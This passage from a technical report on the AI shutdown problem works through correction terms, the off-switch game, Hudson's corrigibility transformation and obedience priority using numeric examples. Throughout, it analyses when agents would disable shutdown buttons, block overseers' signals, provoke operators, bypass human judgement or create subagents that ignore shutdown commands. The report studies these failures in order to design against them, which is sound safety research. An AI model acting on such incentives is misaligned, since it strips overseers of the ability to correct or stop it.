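However, the unanimity rule doesn't protect the button from dilation. If f is 5 and there is an even chance of a press, the agent rejects any tampering that involves a loss before the signal. After the signal, it may accept a loss of up to 2.5 either to prevent a press or to cause one.

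Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of priors is sometimes better off ignoring information, even relevant information. This works in the coin example, where an agent that ignores the signal keeps its n of 5 and its neutrality. But it seems dangerous to build this habit into an agent that people supervise, because an agent that ignored every message that made its beliefs vaguer might ignore an untested operator's warning about a failing machine. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, takes a different approach to the value of evidence and shows that rational agents with imprecise beliefs still defer to their better-informed selves.

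### Preparing the set of priors for the signal

Two of the three features in Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* together allow an agent to plan by reasoning backwards. Galanis (2021) calls these two dynamic consistency, which means the agent sticks to its original plan, and consequentialism, which means its later choices depend only on what can still happen. An agent sensitive to ambiguity generally has to give up one of them, but it can keep both if its priors are restricted to a rectangular set.

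In the coin example, the smallest rectangular set includes a prior on which the first coin lands tails whether or not the two coins match. The worst-case value of an uninterrupted day is therefore 0 both before and after the signal, so f is 0 throughout and the agent has no reason to avoid the signal. In other cases the correction must still change with each message, but the agent already accounts for those changes when it values its position. A message from its overseers can't make its plans worse, so it will accept any free message.

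But the larger set again makes the agent too pessimistic. It would lease out the factory for 1 unit when running it is worth 5 on average, even if the signal never came. The designers also can't prepare the set for every possible signal. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* notes that Epstein and Schneider's strong form of consistency limits updating to particular events, because requiring it for every event would reduce the agent's preferences to expected utility. Messages from overseers are hard to list in advance, and one that the set wasn't built for could cause dilation again.

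The multiplier rule is less pessimistic here. Suppose the agent's best guess is that the second coin is also fair, it distrusts both coins' odds, and θ is 10. It values an uninterrupted day at

−10 ln(½e⁻¹ + ½) ≈ 3.80,

both before the signal and after either version of it, so the correction stays at 3.80. With a different guess about the second coin, the correction would change with the signal, but the agent still wouldn't pay to avoid hearing it, because its plans and later choices agree.

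### Keeping to a plan

Resolute choice, which Thornley relies on, also changes how an agent values evidence. Ye argues that an agent that is sure to follow its best plan should always prefer more free evidence to less, because evidence gives it more plans to choose from, and adding plans can't make the best one worse. For example, someone who won't see a weather forecast can plan either to take an umbrella or to leave it at home, while someone who will see one can also plan to take the umbrella only if the forecast is for rain.

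The factory agent's plan could be to leave the operators alone whatever the signal. The designers then calculate f once, when the agent makes the plan, and the agent judges its options by the beliefs it had at that time. By those beliefs, a correction of 5 stays right, and the signal does no harm.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show how an agent's updated beliefs could support its earlier plan. The agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, and the plan affects which ones. They use a version of Ellsberg's one-urn problem with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. The agent thinks the chance of red is between 1/4 and 5/12. It will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bet on black or red for a prize of 1.

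| Prize if the ball is yellow | Bet planned in advance | Chance of black after "not yellow", all priors | Chance of black after "not yellow", selected priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | black | 4/9 to 4/7 | 1/2 to 4/7 |
| 1 | red | 4/9 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 1/2 |

An agent that updates every prior bets on black in both rows, and so abandons its plan in the second. The selective agent keeps to its plan in both rows, but its beliefs after the same evidence depend on what it had planned, so it violates consequentialism.

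The selective rule can leave a loophole when applied to the button. Suppose f is still 5 and the two coins match. Leaving the operators alone is worth 2.5 + 5b and provoking them is worth 4.4 + b, so leaving them alone is at least as good if b is 0.475 or more. The version of the rule that discards the fewest priors keeps every prior in that range, which is just enough to hold the agent to its plan. If the agent then discovers a gentler provocation that lowers the value of an uninterrupted day by only 0.1, it will provoke the operators, because at b = 0.475 doing so is worth about 4.97 and leaving them alone is worth about 4.88. The plan protected the button only against the kinds of tampering the agent knew about when it made the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff's family of rules also allows the agent to keep only b = 1/2, which would close the loophole.

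### Anticipating later choices

An agent that can't commit to a plan can still predict what it will do. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) studies consistent planning, in which the agent picks the best plan among those it will actually follow. Bradley and Steele compare this approach to that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would otherwise jump overboard when he heard the sirens.

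One of Siniscalchi's examples is particularly awkward for overseers. Put in terms of the factory, a machine has two settings, A and B, and the agent earns 10 if it picks the right one. The operators send a message naming a setting, and every prior gives the message an 80 percent chance of being right. The agent's priors are mixtures of these two:

| | Message A, A right | Message A, B right | Message B, A right | Message B, B right |
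|---|---|---|---|---|
| first prior | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| second prior | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose the message names A. Under the second prior, A is certainly wrong, so picking A has a worst-case value of 0. B has at least a one in nine chance (0.1/0.9) of being right, so the worst-case agent picks B. If the message names B, it picks A for the same reason. The agent therefore does the opposite of what the operators advise, even though it thinks their advice is probably right.

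In advance, the agent values its position at 1 without the message, because either setting could have as little as a 10 percent chance of being right. With the message, it values its position at 2 if it expects to do the opposite of what the message advises, and at 8 if it can bind itself to follow the advice. So the agent welcomes the message but would gain far more if it could also commit. In other cases, an agent refuses free information. Siniscalchi sees this as a similar trade-off, in which the agent stays ignorant to avoid later choosing something it now rejects.

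Consistent planning gives the factory agent a reason to interfere with its button before the coin signal arrives. If the designers will recalculate f after the signal, the agent foresees that f will drop to 0. Under its present beliefs, an uninterrupted day is worth 5 and a press will leave it with 0, so it expects 5 − 5q, or 2.5 if a press is as likely as not. It would give up as much as 2.5 in expected value to block the signal or disable the button. If f will stay at 5, the agent foresees that it will provoke the operators after the signal, which its present beliefs count as a loss of 0.1. It would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid the signal or to remove its own means of provoking them. Recalculating f therefore protects the button after the signal but gives the agent a reason to disable it beforehand, and leaving f unchanged has nearly the opposite effect.

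The overseers can reduce the problem by making their own reliability less ambiguous. Suppose the signal is an adviser's report on the customer's coin, and the agent knows that the adviser is right at least 60 percent of the time. The recalculated correction is 6 after a report of heads and 0 after tails. In advance, a press is worth 3 on average, still 2 less than an uninterrupted day. If the agent instead knows that the adviser is right exactly 80 percent of the time, the corrections are 8 and 2. These average 5, the same as an uninterrupted day, so the agent has no reason to block the report or the button.

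## Is it safer to make the agent unsure what humans want?

An agent that is unsure what people want, and trusts them to judge its plans correctly, has a positive reason to keep its shutdown button working, even without a correction term. This reason holds under ambiguity about how good the agent's plans are, but a small doubt about people's judgement can remove it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. The human knows the value, U, of the agent's plan but can't write it down for the agent, which has only a probability distribution over U. The agent can act at once, bypassing the off button, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, by telling the human its plan and waiting for the human to allow it or press the button.

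Suppose the factory agent's plan for the day is worth either 30 or −10 to the operators, with even odds, so it is worth 10 on average. The operators know which it is. If the agent defers, they allow a good plan and stop a bad one, and the agent expects 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. That is 5 more than it expects from going ahead without deferring, so it would give up as much as 5 to keep its button working.

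In general, let G be the plan's expected gain, P(U > 0) × E(U | U > 0), and let L be its expected loss, P(U < 0) × E(−U | U < 0). Acting is worth G − L and deferring is worth G, so the incentive to defer is

G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

The agent's incentive to defer to the human is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as their main theorem and compare it to Good's theorem on free evidence.

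The theorem assumes that the human always makes the right decision, that asking does not reduce the payoff, and that the agent has the same goal as the human and maximises its expected value. The human's competence is essential because if a random device stopped the agent half the time, deferring would be worth 5, and the agent would rather bypass the device and get 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see a parallel with the 2015 indifference results, where the agent learns nothing from a button press about whether its work is good.

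The agent's uncertainty also has to last. The incentive shrinks to nothing as the agent becomes sure of U, and an agent with another source of information might disable the button, learn what it needs from that source and decide for itself. Designers can't simply add more uncertainty. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more options.

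### Ambiguity about the plan

The theorem uses a single probability distribution, but the incentive doesn't depend on having one. This follows from comparing the payoffs case by case.

| Plan's value to the operators | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring always yields the larger of U and 0, so neither of the other options ever does better. An agent respects dominance if it ranks an option at least as high as any alternative that never does better. Any such agent therefore ranks deferring at least as high as the other two options. Worst-case agents, smooth agents, multiplier agents and agents that follow the unanimity rule all respect dominance.

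Ambiguity can even strengthen the incentive to keep the button. If the agent knows only that the chance of a good plan is between one quarter and three quarters, the worst-case value is 0 for acting and 7.5 for deferring. The agent would give up as much as 7.5 to keep its button, while an agent that believes the odds are even would give up 5.

Dominance guarantees only that deferring is no worse than the other options. If the agent considers every probability possible, including certainty that the plan is bad, deferring and switching off both have a worst case of 0. The agent may then switch itself off without asking, which is safe but useless.

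In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that agents averse to ambiguity sometimes avoid information, so they may not want to learn what people prefer. This is a danger if the agent hears the answer and then chooses for itself, as the worst-case agent did when it heard its operators' advice and did the opposite. Making the human's decision take effect automatically avoids the danger, because the agent then has no later choice to worry about. Neth notes that this difference doesn't matter in the original game, where the human is always right.

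### Mistakes by the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. To model mistakes, they assume a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer is then

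σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is how fast the human's chance of approving a plan rises with the plan's value. A correction is a decision that overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if corrections happened at random. An agent that is confident in its plan and doubts the human's judgment will bypass the button.

Neth shows how little doubt this can take, using an example adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −10 to 90 to her. That means a 90 percent chance that she would like the hotel, with an average value of 45, and a 10 percent chance that she wouldn't, with an average value of −5. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

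Now suppose that Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Asking is then worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 if ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent. A bad phone line could cause that many errors, and so could lies or self-deception. Neth adds that an even more confident Rob would stop asking at an even lower error rate. The general threshold is L/(G + L), which is 25 percent for the factory plan.

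Some mistakes matter more than others. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about U and let the human's error rate differ between good and bad plans. If the human wrongly stops good plans at rate d and wrongly allows bad ones at rate e, deferring is worth (1 − d)G − eL. It beats acting when

dG < (1 − e)L.

For Rob, G is 81 times as large as L. If Alice never turns down a hotel she would like, Rob should ask her even if she approves nine out of ten bad ones. But if she never approves a bad hotel, Rob stops asking once she turns down 1.3 percent of good ones. Operators who press the button too readily therefore weaken a confident agent's deference more than operators who press it too rarely.

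With ε at 2 percent, asking Alice and doing what she says is worth 39.68 to Rob. Asking her and then choosing freely is worth 40, because he would book the hotel whatever she said. Rob therefore isn't avoiding information if he refuses to commit to her answer, since Good's theorem gives him a reason to hear it but no reason to obey it.

### When the error rate is ambiguous

Rob may not know how reliable Alice is. Suppose the error rate could be anything from 0 to 5 percent. The worst case for deferring is

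40.5 − 41 × 0.05 = 38.45,

while booking without asking is still worth 40. A worst-case agent therefore books without asking.

Ambiguity alone can change whether the agent asks. An agent that puts the error rate at exactly 1 percent will ask, because asking is worth 40.09. An agent that knows only that the rate is between 0 and 2 percent plans for 2 percent, values asking at 39.68 and doesn't ask. The dominance argument doesn't rule this out, because a wrong answer makes deferring worse than acting when the plan is good and worse than switching off when it is bad.

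Caution doesn't always count against the human, however. If the chance of a good factory plan is between one quarter and three quarters, and the operators' error rate is between 0 and 5 percent, deferring has a worst-case value of

0.25 × 0.95 × 30 − 0.75 × 0.05 × 10 = 6.75.

Acting still has a worst-case value of 0, so this agent prefers to defer by a wide margin. It finds its plan much more ambiguous than its operators' judgement. Rob, by contrast, is sure about the odds that Alice will like the hotel and unsure only about her answer.

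If the error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5 percent, the unanimity rule allows Rob either to ask or to book, because asking is better at one end of the range and worse at the other. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, Rob would keep asking if asking is the status quo.

### Wrong models of the human

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study an agent that infers what a human values from a series of orders. They prove that the best possible agent obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. If the human does make mistakes, the agent gradually learns to do better than its orders, and eventually follows only the correct ones.

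This helps the human if the agent's model is correct. Milli and colleagues also tested agents with wrong models. An agent whose model left out some of the things the human cared about obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than an agent that always obeyed. An agent whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore suggest giving agents models that are too complex rather than too simple.

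In one of their examples, the agent scores actions on two features and tries to learn how much weight the human gives each. Three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle action best, so the agent never follows an order to take it. If the middle action were shutdown, one of the other two would always look at least as good, and the agent would treat every shutdown order as a mistake, however often the human repeated it.

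How the agent estimates the weights also matters. The agent that is best in theory averages over all the weights it considers possible. Milli and colleagues found that an agent is more obedient at first if it instead picks the weights that make the orders so far most likely. This agent also behaves the same way if it is wrong about how error-prone the human is. They argue this robustness could be worth more than being optimal under a perfect model.

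They also propose a safeguard, in which the agent obeys for a fixed number of steps and checks whether its model would have predicted the orders. If not, it defers from then on. Carey describes an agent that would pass this test and still be dangerous. Its model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and when the agent chooses that action for itself, it always performs the bad one. The agent predicts the human's orders perfectly, so it stops deferring and repeatedly performs the bad action. If the good action were shutdown, the agent could ignore shutdown commands permanently.

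The theorems don't apply to Carey's agent with a reversed sign in its reward function, for a similar reason. They assume that the agent forms correct beliefs about what the human values, but this agent misreads the evidence, so more orders don't bring its beliefs closer to the truth. Carey adds that an error in the agent's prior could cause the same problem.

### Private information

People who reason perfectly may still lack facts that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

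| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always defers, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code is worth −1 on average. A human with version 2.0 agrees, because it is worth 2 on average. The result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern, which yields

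(3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

No other pair of strategies does as well. The best agent therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. Deferring no longer dominates, because a human with version 1.0 would stop legacy code worth 3.

Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without any loss if the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. If the agent knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less, as can giving the agent less information or letting the two exchange short messages. More information or communication never lowers the best payoff the pair can achieve, so designers who measured only performance wouldn't notice that the agent had become less willing to defer.

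### Replies to the objections

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, accept that people make mistakes and conclude that the agent has to be uncertain about what humans want. An agent that is already sure learns nothing by deferring to an error-prone human and may do worse because of the human's mistakes.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon develop the argument in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, where they also reply to Neth. One of Neth's objections is that exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute, so real agents will only approximate it. The three ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned from 30 noisy choices by a human. An agent that used a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while agents using three approximate Bayesian methods deferred at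 similar rates. This is good evidence that rough uncertainty is better than none. But Neth objects that approximation removes the guarantee, and simulations can't restore it.

Neth also suggests that agents may need imprecise probabilities when they have too little information for precise ones. But an agent can use precise probabilities to learn about a person whose own beliefs or preferences are imprecise. Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can make them look irrational and give the agent a reason to overrule them. If they can say so instead, deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. That is a good argument for letting people leave such choices open, but it doesn't help with Rob, who is unsure about Alice's error rate, not about whether her preferences are complete.

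They prove that a person gains nothing by lying to an agent that serves that person's interests. The agent could still be misled by a bad phone line or by the person's self-deception. They model human error as random noise, and in that model an uncertain agent defers only if it calculates that deferring is better, which is close to what Neth argues. They accept that the result of Garber and colleagues undermines the original guarantee, and leave the problem for future work.

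David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may prefer to keep running before anyone objects, but a request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, especially if people can say how worried they are. Many agents would then want to shut down. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects them to resist anyway must assume that they are badly confused about human preferences, or care little about them, even when people state those preferences emphatically.

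The hotel example shows how strong this evidence can be. Before Alice answers, Rob values the booking at 40. With an error rate of 2 percent, a refusal lowers that to

(0.018 × 45 − 0.098 × 5) / 0.116 ≈ 2.8.

One refusal removes 93 percent of the booking's value, but Rob would still book. A second refusal, with an independent 2 percent chance of error, would lower the value to about −4.8, and Rob would stop. Operators can therefore make a request more convincing by repeating it through a separate channel. Repetition helps much less if the same problem could affect both answers, as when Alice is deceiving herself or a hijacker controls both channels.

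### Failures shared with the correction term

A correction term only has to match the agent's own belief, even if that belief is false, whereas an uncertain agent needs a nearly accurate belief about people's judgement. For example, if Alice is never wrong but Rob thinks she errs 2 percent of the time, Rob bypasses her. Neither design protects people from the reversed sign that Carey describes.

The uncertain agent's positive incentive gives it an advantage over a neutral one. The factory agent would give up as many as 5 units to repair a jammed button, whereas an agent with the 2015 correction would give up nothing. But that advantage can be small. If the burden on Alice of answering Rob's question exceeds 0.5, Rob books without asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that once messages carry a penalty, an agent that is certain what people want always avoids supervision, even if the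 people never make mistakes. They advise anyone who values supervising an agent not to penalise it for asking.

The margin also shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If experience raises the agent's estimate of the chance that the factory plan is good from 50 to 99 percent, L falls from 5 to 0.1. The agent will then bypass the button if doing so saves more than 0.1, or if it thinks the operators err more than about 0.3 percent of the time. A capable agent that has learned a lot would therefore have almost as little reason to protect its button as a neutral agent.

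Manipulation is a problem for both designs. Neth points out that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and that an agent might have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. Deferring to people offers little protection if the agent has changed what they want, just as obedience didn't help the manipulated operator in Carey and Everitt's example.

Designers make the agent unsure what humans want because they can't write down a correct reward function. Neth replies that a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to specify, and that whether the agent defers depends on that prior once people can send misleading signals. In Neth's example, the agent has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the agent were confident enough that people would approve, and slightly doubtful that it would understand their answer,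 it would carry out the plan without asking.

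## Can a design keep beliefs out of the shutdown decision?

A designer can make an agent obey a shutdown command regardless of what it believes about the value of its work. It is harder to stop beliefs from influencing actions that only change how likely the command is to come or to take effect. A correction term calculated separately within each of the agent's models works for those actions too, but it requires a kind of utility that standard decision theory doesn't allow. Two other designs, Rubi Hudson's corrigibility transformation and strict priority for shutdown commands, don't use a correction term.

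### A separate correction for each model

A single correction can balance the pressed and unpressed cases under every prior only if the difference between them is always the same. The designer can instead apply the 2015 formula once per model. Each model p in the agent's set then has its own correction,

f_p = n_p − s_p.

If the chance of a press under that model is q_p, the agent's expected utility under p is

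(1 − q_p)n_p + q_p(s_p + n_p − s_p)
= n_p.

The press probability doesn't affect an option's expected utility under any model, even if the models disagree about that probability. The worst-case rule, Hurwicz's rule, the smooth rule and the unanimity rule use only these expected utilities, so an agent that follows any of them is neutral.

In the electricity example, the corrections of 16 and −8 make the pressed and unpressed cases equal at each price.

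| Electricity | No press | Press, with its own correction | Fair coin decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| expensive | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The worst-case agent would have given up 6 for the coin toss when the correction was a constant 4. Now it would give up nothing for the toss. But it also overlooks a real hedge against the price of electricity, so it would accept the same bad lease as an agent with an enlarged, rectangular set of priors.

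Separate corrections also help when a signal makes beliefs vaguer. Take the customer's coin again, with a second coin that lands heads with unknown chance b. If the coins match, the model with bias b values an uninterrupted day at 10b, so its correction is 10b. If they differ, both are 10(1 − b). Before the signal, that model's correction averages

½ × 10b + ½ × 10(1 − b) = 5,

which is what an uninterrupted day is worth. An agent that judges the future by its present beliefs therefore has no reason to block the signal or disable the button beforehand. With a single recalculated correction, it would have given up as much as 2.5 to do either. An agent that judges the future by the value it will assign after the signal would still avoid the signal, because its worst-case value for the day still falls from 5 to 0.

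### Utility that depends on the model

In standard theory, utility depends only on the outcome, and models determine only how likely each outcome is. With separate corrections, utility also depends on the model. In the factory with the new product, for example, the outcome in which the factory stands idle after a press has a utility of 16 under the model in which the product sells and 4 under the model in which it fails.

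Savage's proof that consistent choices reveal a probability and a utility assumes state independence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* explains that this means the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world. Without this assumption, choices no longer separate beliefs from values. If an agent values a bet at 5, it may give the winning state a probability of one half and the prize a utility of 10 in that state, or a probability of one quarter and a utility of 20. People testing an agent with separate corrections would find it harder to work out what it believed.

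Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon drop state independence themselves, for a different reason. Their machine learns the utility of whole courses of action from a person's choices, and they infer from the data whether beliefs and values separate. But a correction that varies by model departs further from state independence than a utility that varies by state. Everyone will know the price of electricity by evening, but nobody ever observes that a product had a 75 percent chance of selling, especially on a day when the factory was shut. A reward signal therefore couldn't deliver such a correction after the button is pressed, so the design suits an agent that plans with explicit models better than one that learns from rewards.

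### Averaging the models

A designer could return to standard theory by averaging the models into one belief and calculating one correction from it. The agent would stay neutral about q, but it could choose actions for the evidence they would give about which model is true.

Suppose the agent gives even weights to strong demand, where a day is worth 16, and weak demand, where it is worth 4. It can build an arm that presses the button on 90 percent of weak-demand days and 10 percent of strong-demand days. If nothing presses the button, demand is now 90 percent likely to be strong, so

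n = 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 4 = 14.8.

Without the arm, n is 10, and the agent would give up as much as 4.8 to have the arm. If the agent corrects each model separately, the two models' values stay at 16 and 4 and average 10 with or without the arm. The agent can have a single overall belief and avoid this problem if it corrects each model before averaging.

This protects only against news about which model is true. If "the coin is fair" is one model, an arm that presses the button on tails still raises n_p from 5 to 10. Treating heads and tails as separate models removes the gain, but under the tails model the arm always presses the button, so there are no unpressed outcomes from which to calculate n_p. The designer then has to specify what the day would have been worth if something outside the agent's control had prevented the button from being pressed. With models this fine-grained, the design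 comes close to Carey and Everitt's causal indifference, which also treats the shutdown request as something set from outside.

Separate corrections don't solve the subagent problem. The shutdown value cancels within every model, so the agent still writes machine software that ignores the command if that saves a hundredth of a unit.

### Hudson's free refusal

*Corrigibility Transformation*, which Hudson published in 2025 and revised in 2026, starts by letting the agent refuse to shut down. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's less formal account, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent expects under its original goal if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards. (Here s is a situation, not the shutdown value.) The construction has four steps.

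1. The agent receives Q(s, a) as an immediate reward for choosing a, and gives no weight to later rewards. It still picks the actions that its original goal favours, including any that protect it from shutdown.
2. Each action now comes in two versions. With a₀ the agent refuses any shutdown or change of goal that arrives while it acts, and with a₁ it accepts. Refusing is free, so the original goal no longer gives the agent a reason to pay for blocking the signal.
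3. The designer pays Q(s, a₀), the value of refusing, for both versions. The agent now gains nothing by refusing.
4. Accepting earns a small bonus, δ, so the reward for accepting is Q(s, a₀) + δ.

In the factory, suppose that a shutdown signal comes on half of all days, disabling the signal costs 0.5, and δ is 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
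| work, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| work, accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| disable the signal, refuse | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| disable the signal, accept | 9.5 | 9.6 |

The agent works, and it accepts shutdown if a signal comes. It has no reason to provoke a signal, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept shutdown, even if no signal comes.

For any given action, accepting earns the agent exactly δ more than refusing, whatever it believes about the day. If δ is 0.1 and the day could be worth anything from 4 to 16, the agent earns between 4 and 16 by refusing and between 4.1 and 16.1 by accepting. Accepting is better under every prior, so an agent following any of the rules for vague beliefs in this report's factory examples would accept.

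This assumes that the agent holds its beliefs fixed while it compares the two versions. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* models agents as choosing by what their actions cause, and for readers who doubt that training would produce such agents, it treats this way of choosing as part of the specification. An agent that took its own acceptance as evidence of a bad situation might refuse despite the bonus.

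The transformation also removes the incentive to build the arm that presses the button on tails. The 2015 design values an action by how well things go if nobody presses the button, while Hudson's values it by how well things go if the agent refuses to shut down. An agent that refuses keeps running whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the coin is worth 5 with or without the arm. The agent also cannot gain by persuading its designers to recalculate its reward, because it receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

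When a critic has to learn Q, the training algorithm stores the agent's experiences and learns from them only after an action that accepts updates, since learning is an update. For each stored step, it samples several actions in the situation that followed. It scores each action by the critic's estimate of Q(s, a₀), plus δ if the action accepts updates. It then makes the actions with above-average scores more likely. It also moves the critic's estimate towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next situation.

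When no signal arrives, refusing and accepting lead to the same results, so the critic can learn about both from these cases. But it can learn what happens after a refused signal only when the agent refuses one, which a well-trained agent never does. *Corrigibility Transformation* suggests letting the accepting actions sometimes fail to accept, less often as training goes on. Once these failures become rare, the critic's estimate for refusing a signal is based on old evidence.

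### The theorem and its weak point

*Corrigibility Transformation* calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through approved channels were certain to have no effect. Under its main theorem, the transformation makes any "basic" goal corrigible, where a basic goal is one that doesn't value the agent's keeping that goal for its own sake. The theorem also guarantees that the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal until the first update request, provided that the world doesn't treat the agent differently because of its goal. The paper also shows that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard.

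The proof relies on an equality. Refusing must lead to the same results whether updates work normally or have no effect, which is true only if refusal always succeeds. Suppose the agent believes that refusal fails 20 percent of the time. The direct route, working without touching the signal, is then worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 9.

Disabling the signal is still worth 9.5. The bonus adds δ to both options, so the agent disables the signal and also receives the bonus for being willing to accept it.

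In general, disabling the signal pays if it costs less than

(chance of a signal) × (chance that refusal fails) × (loss from shutdown).

If disabling the signal lowers utility by 0.5, the agent in the factory disables it when it thinks refusal fails more than 10 percent of the time. If the agent also thinks shutdown would wreck the machines and make the day worth −20, the threshold falls to 3.3 percent. The value of shutdown, which had no effect on the choice between accepting and refusing, now affects whether a signal can arrive.

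Ambiguity about the failure rate can also affect whether an agent disables the signal. A worst-case agent that believes the rate is somewhere between 0 and 20 percent plans for 20 percent and disables the signal. An agent with the same beliefs that follows the unanimity rule may either disable the signal or leave it alone, though with inertia it would leave a working signal in place.

An agent could have good reason to expect refusal to fail. If it refused a request, its operators might cut the power, much as Taylor expected operators to look for other methods when a button jams. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* accepts that the agent still has an incentive to resist shutdown through unapproved channels, but suggests that this incentive is weaker if the agent expects operators to try approved channels first. That expectation helps less here, because Q(s, a₀) describes a case in which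 the agent has already refused a request made through an approved channel.

The designer could calculate Q as if a refused signal had no consequences, not even a response from the operators. The direct route would be worth 10 again, but the critic would have to make predictions about a situation that may never occur. Another remedy is a dead man's switch, which Hudson lists among possible shutdown signals. It sends a signal when something disrupts the other channels. If tampering always triggered the switch and refusal still failed 20 percent of the time, disabling the signal would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 = 7.5, less than the direct route's 9, but the agent has to believe that the switch works.

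A variant in the paper lets beliefs affect the shutdown decision in a second way. If the original goal might benefit from an update, the designer can give the agent the value of refusing or the value of accepting, whichever is higher. In the factory, when electricity is expensive, work is worth 4 and shutdown is worth 12. With a signal half the time, accepting is worth 8. Provoking the operators until they press 90 percent of the time lowers the value of work to 3 but raises the value of accepting to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.1, so the agent provokes them. Giving the agent only the value of refusing would remove that incentive.

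The basic transformation doesn't solve the subagent problem either, since software that ignores the command still scores 10 against 9.99. An extension lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates, and penalises it for creating any that aren't corrigible. The penalty is larger than the largest possible difference in value between actions, so no gain from creating such an agent can outweigh it. But the designer needs a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. *Corrigibility Transformation* suggests that, in the short term, the list could cover training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list wouldn't include creating ordinary control software for a machine.

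### Strict priority for obedience

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe each of the agent's options by whether the agent shuts down and what happens to its task. The agent should never block a shutdown that the human has ordered or cause one that the human hasn't. Its preferences about tasks should also be independent of its preferences about shutdown, which makes its utility the sum of one part for shutdown and one for the task.

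After an order to shut down, shutting down would have to be worth more to the agent than staying on, by a margin larger than any difference in value between tasks. Without an order, staying on would have to be worth more by the same margin. No fixed value for shutdown can meet both conditions, so the value must depend on the order, which amounts to a bonus for obeying.

In a factory where days are worth between 4 and 16, the bonus has to exceed 12. If ten days' work is at stake, it has to exceed 120, and no finite bonus is large enough for every number of days. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless, because infinity plus 4 equals infinity plus 16. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon instead keep two scores, one for obedience and one for the task, and compare the task scores only when the obedience scores tie. Economists call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no amount of the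 lower good adds up to the higher one.

If the agent can choose whether to obey, it obeys without consulting any belief about n, s or q. The three recommend building this ordering into the agent and learning only the task values from people's choices. If the training data didn't record whether a person had ordered a shutdown, the agent would learn whichever preference appeared more often.

### When obedience is only probable

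Most actions only change the probability that the agent obeys, and an agent that ranks options first by that probability will give up any amount of work to raise it slightly. Suppose the agent is sure it can obey an order to carry on, but thinks the machines would fail to stop in 1 percent of shutdowns. If a day of tests would cut that to 0.1 percent, the agent will run them, however much work it has to give up.

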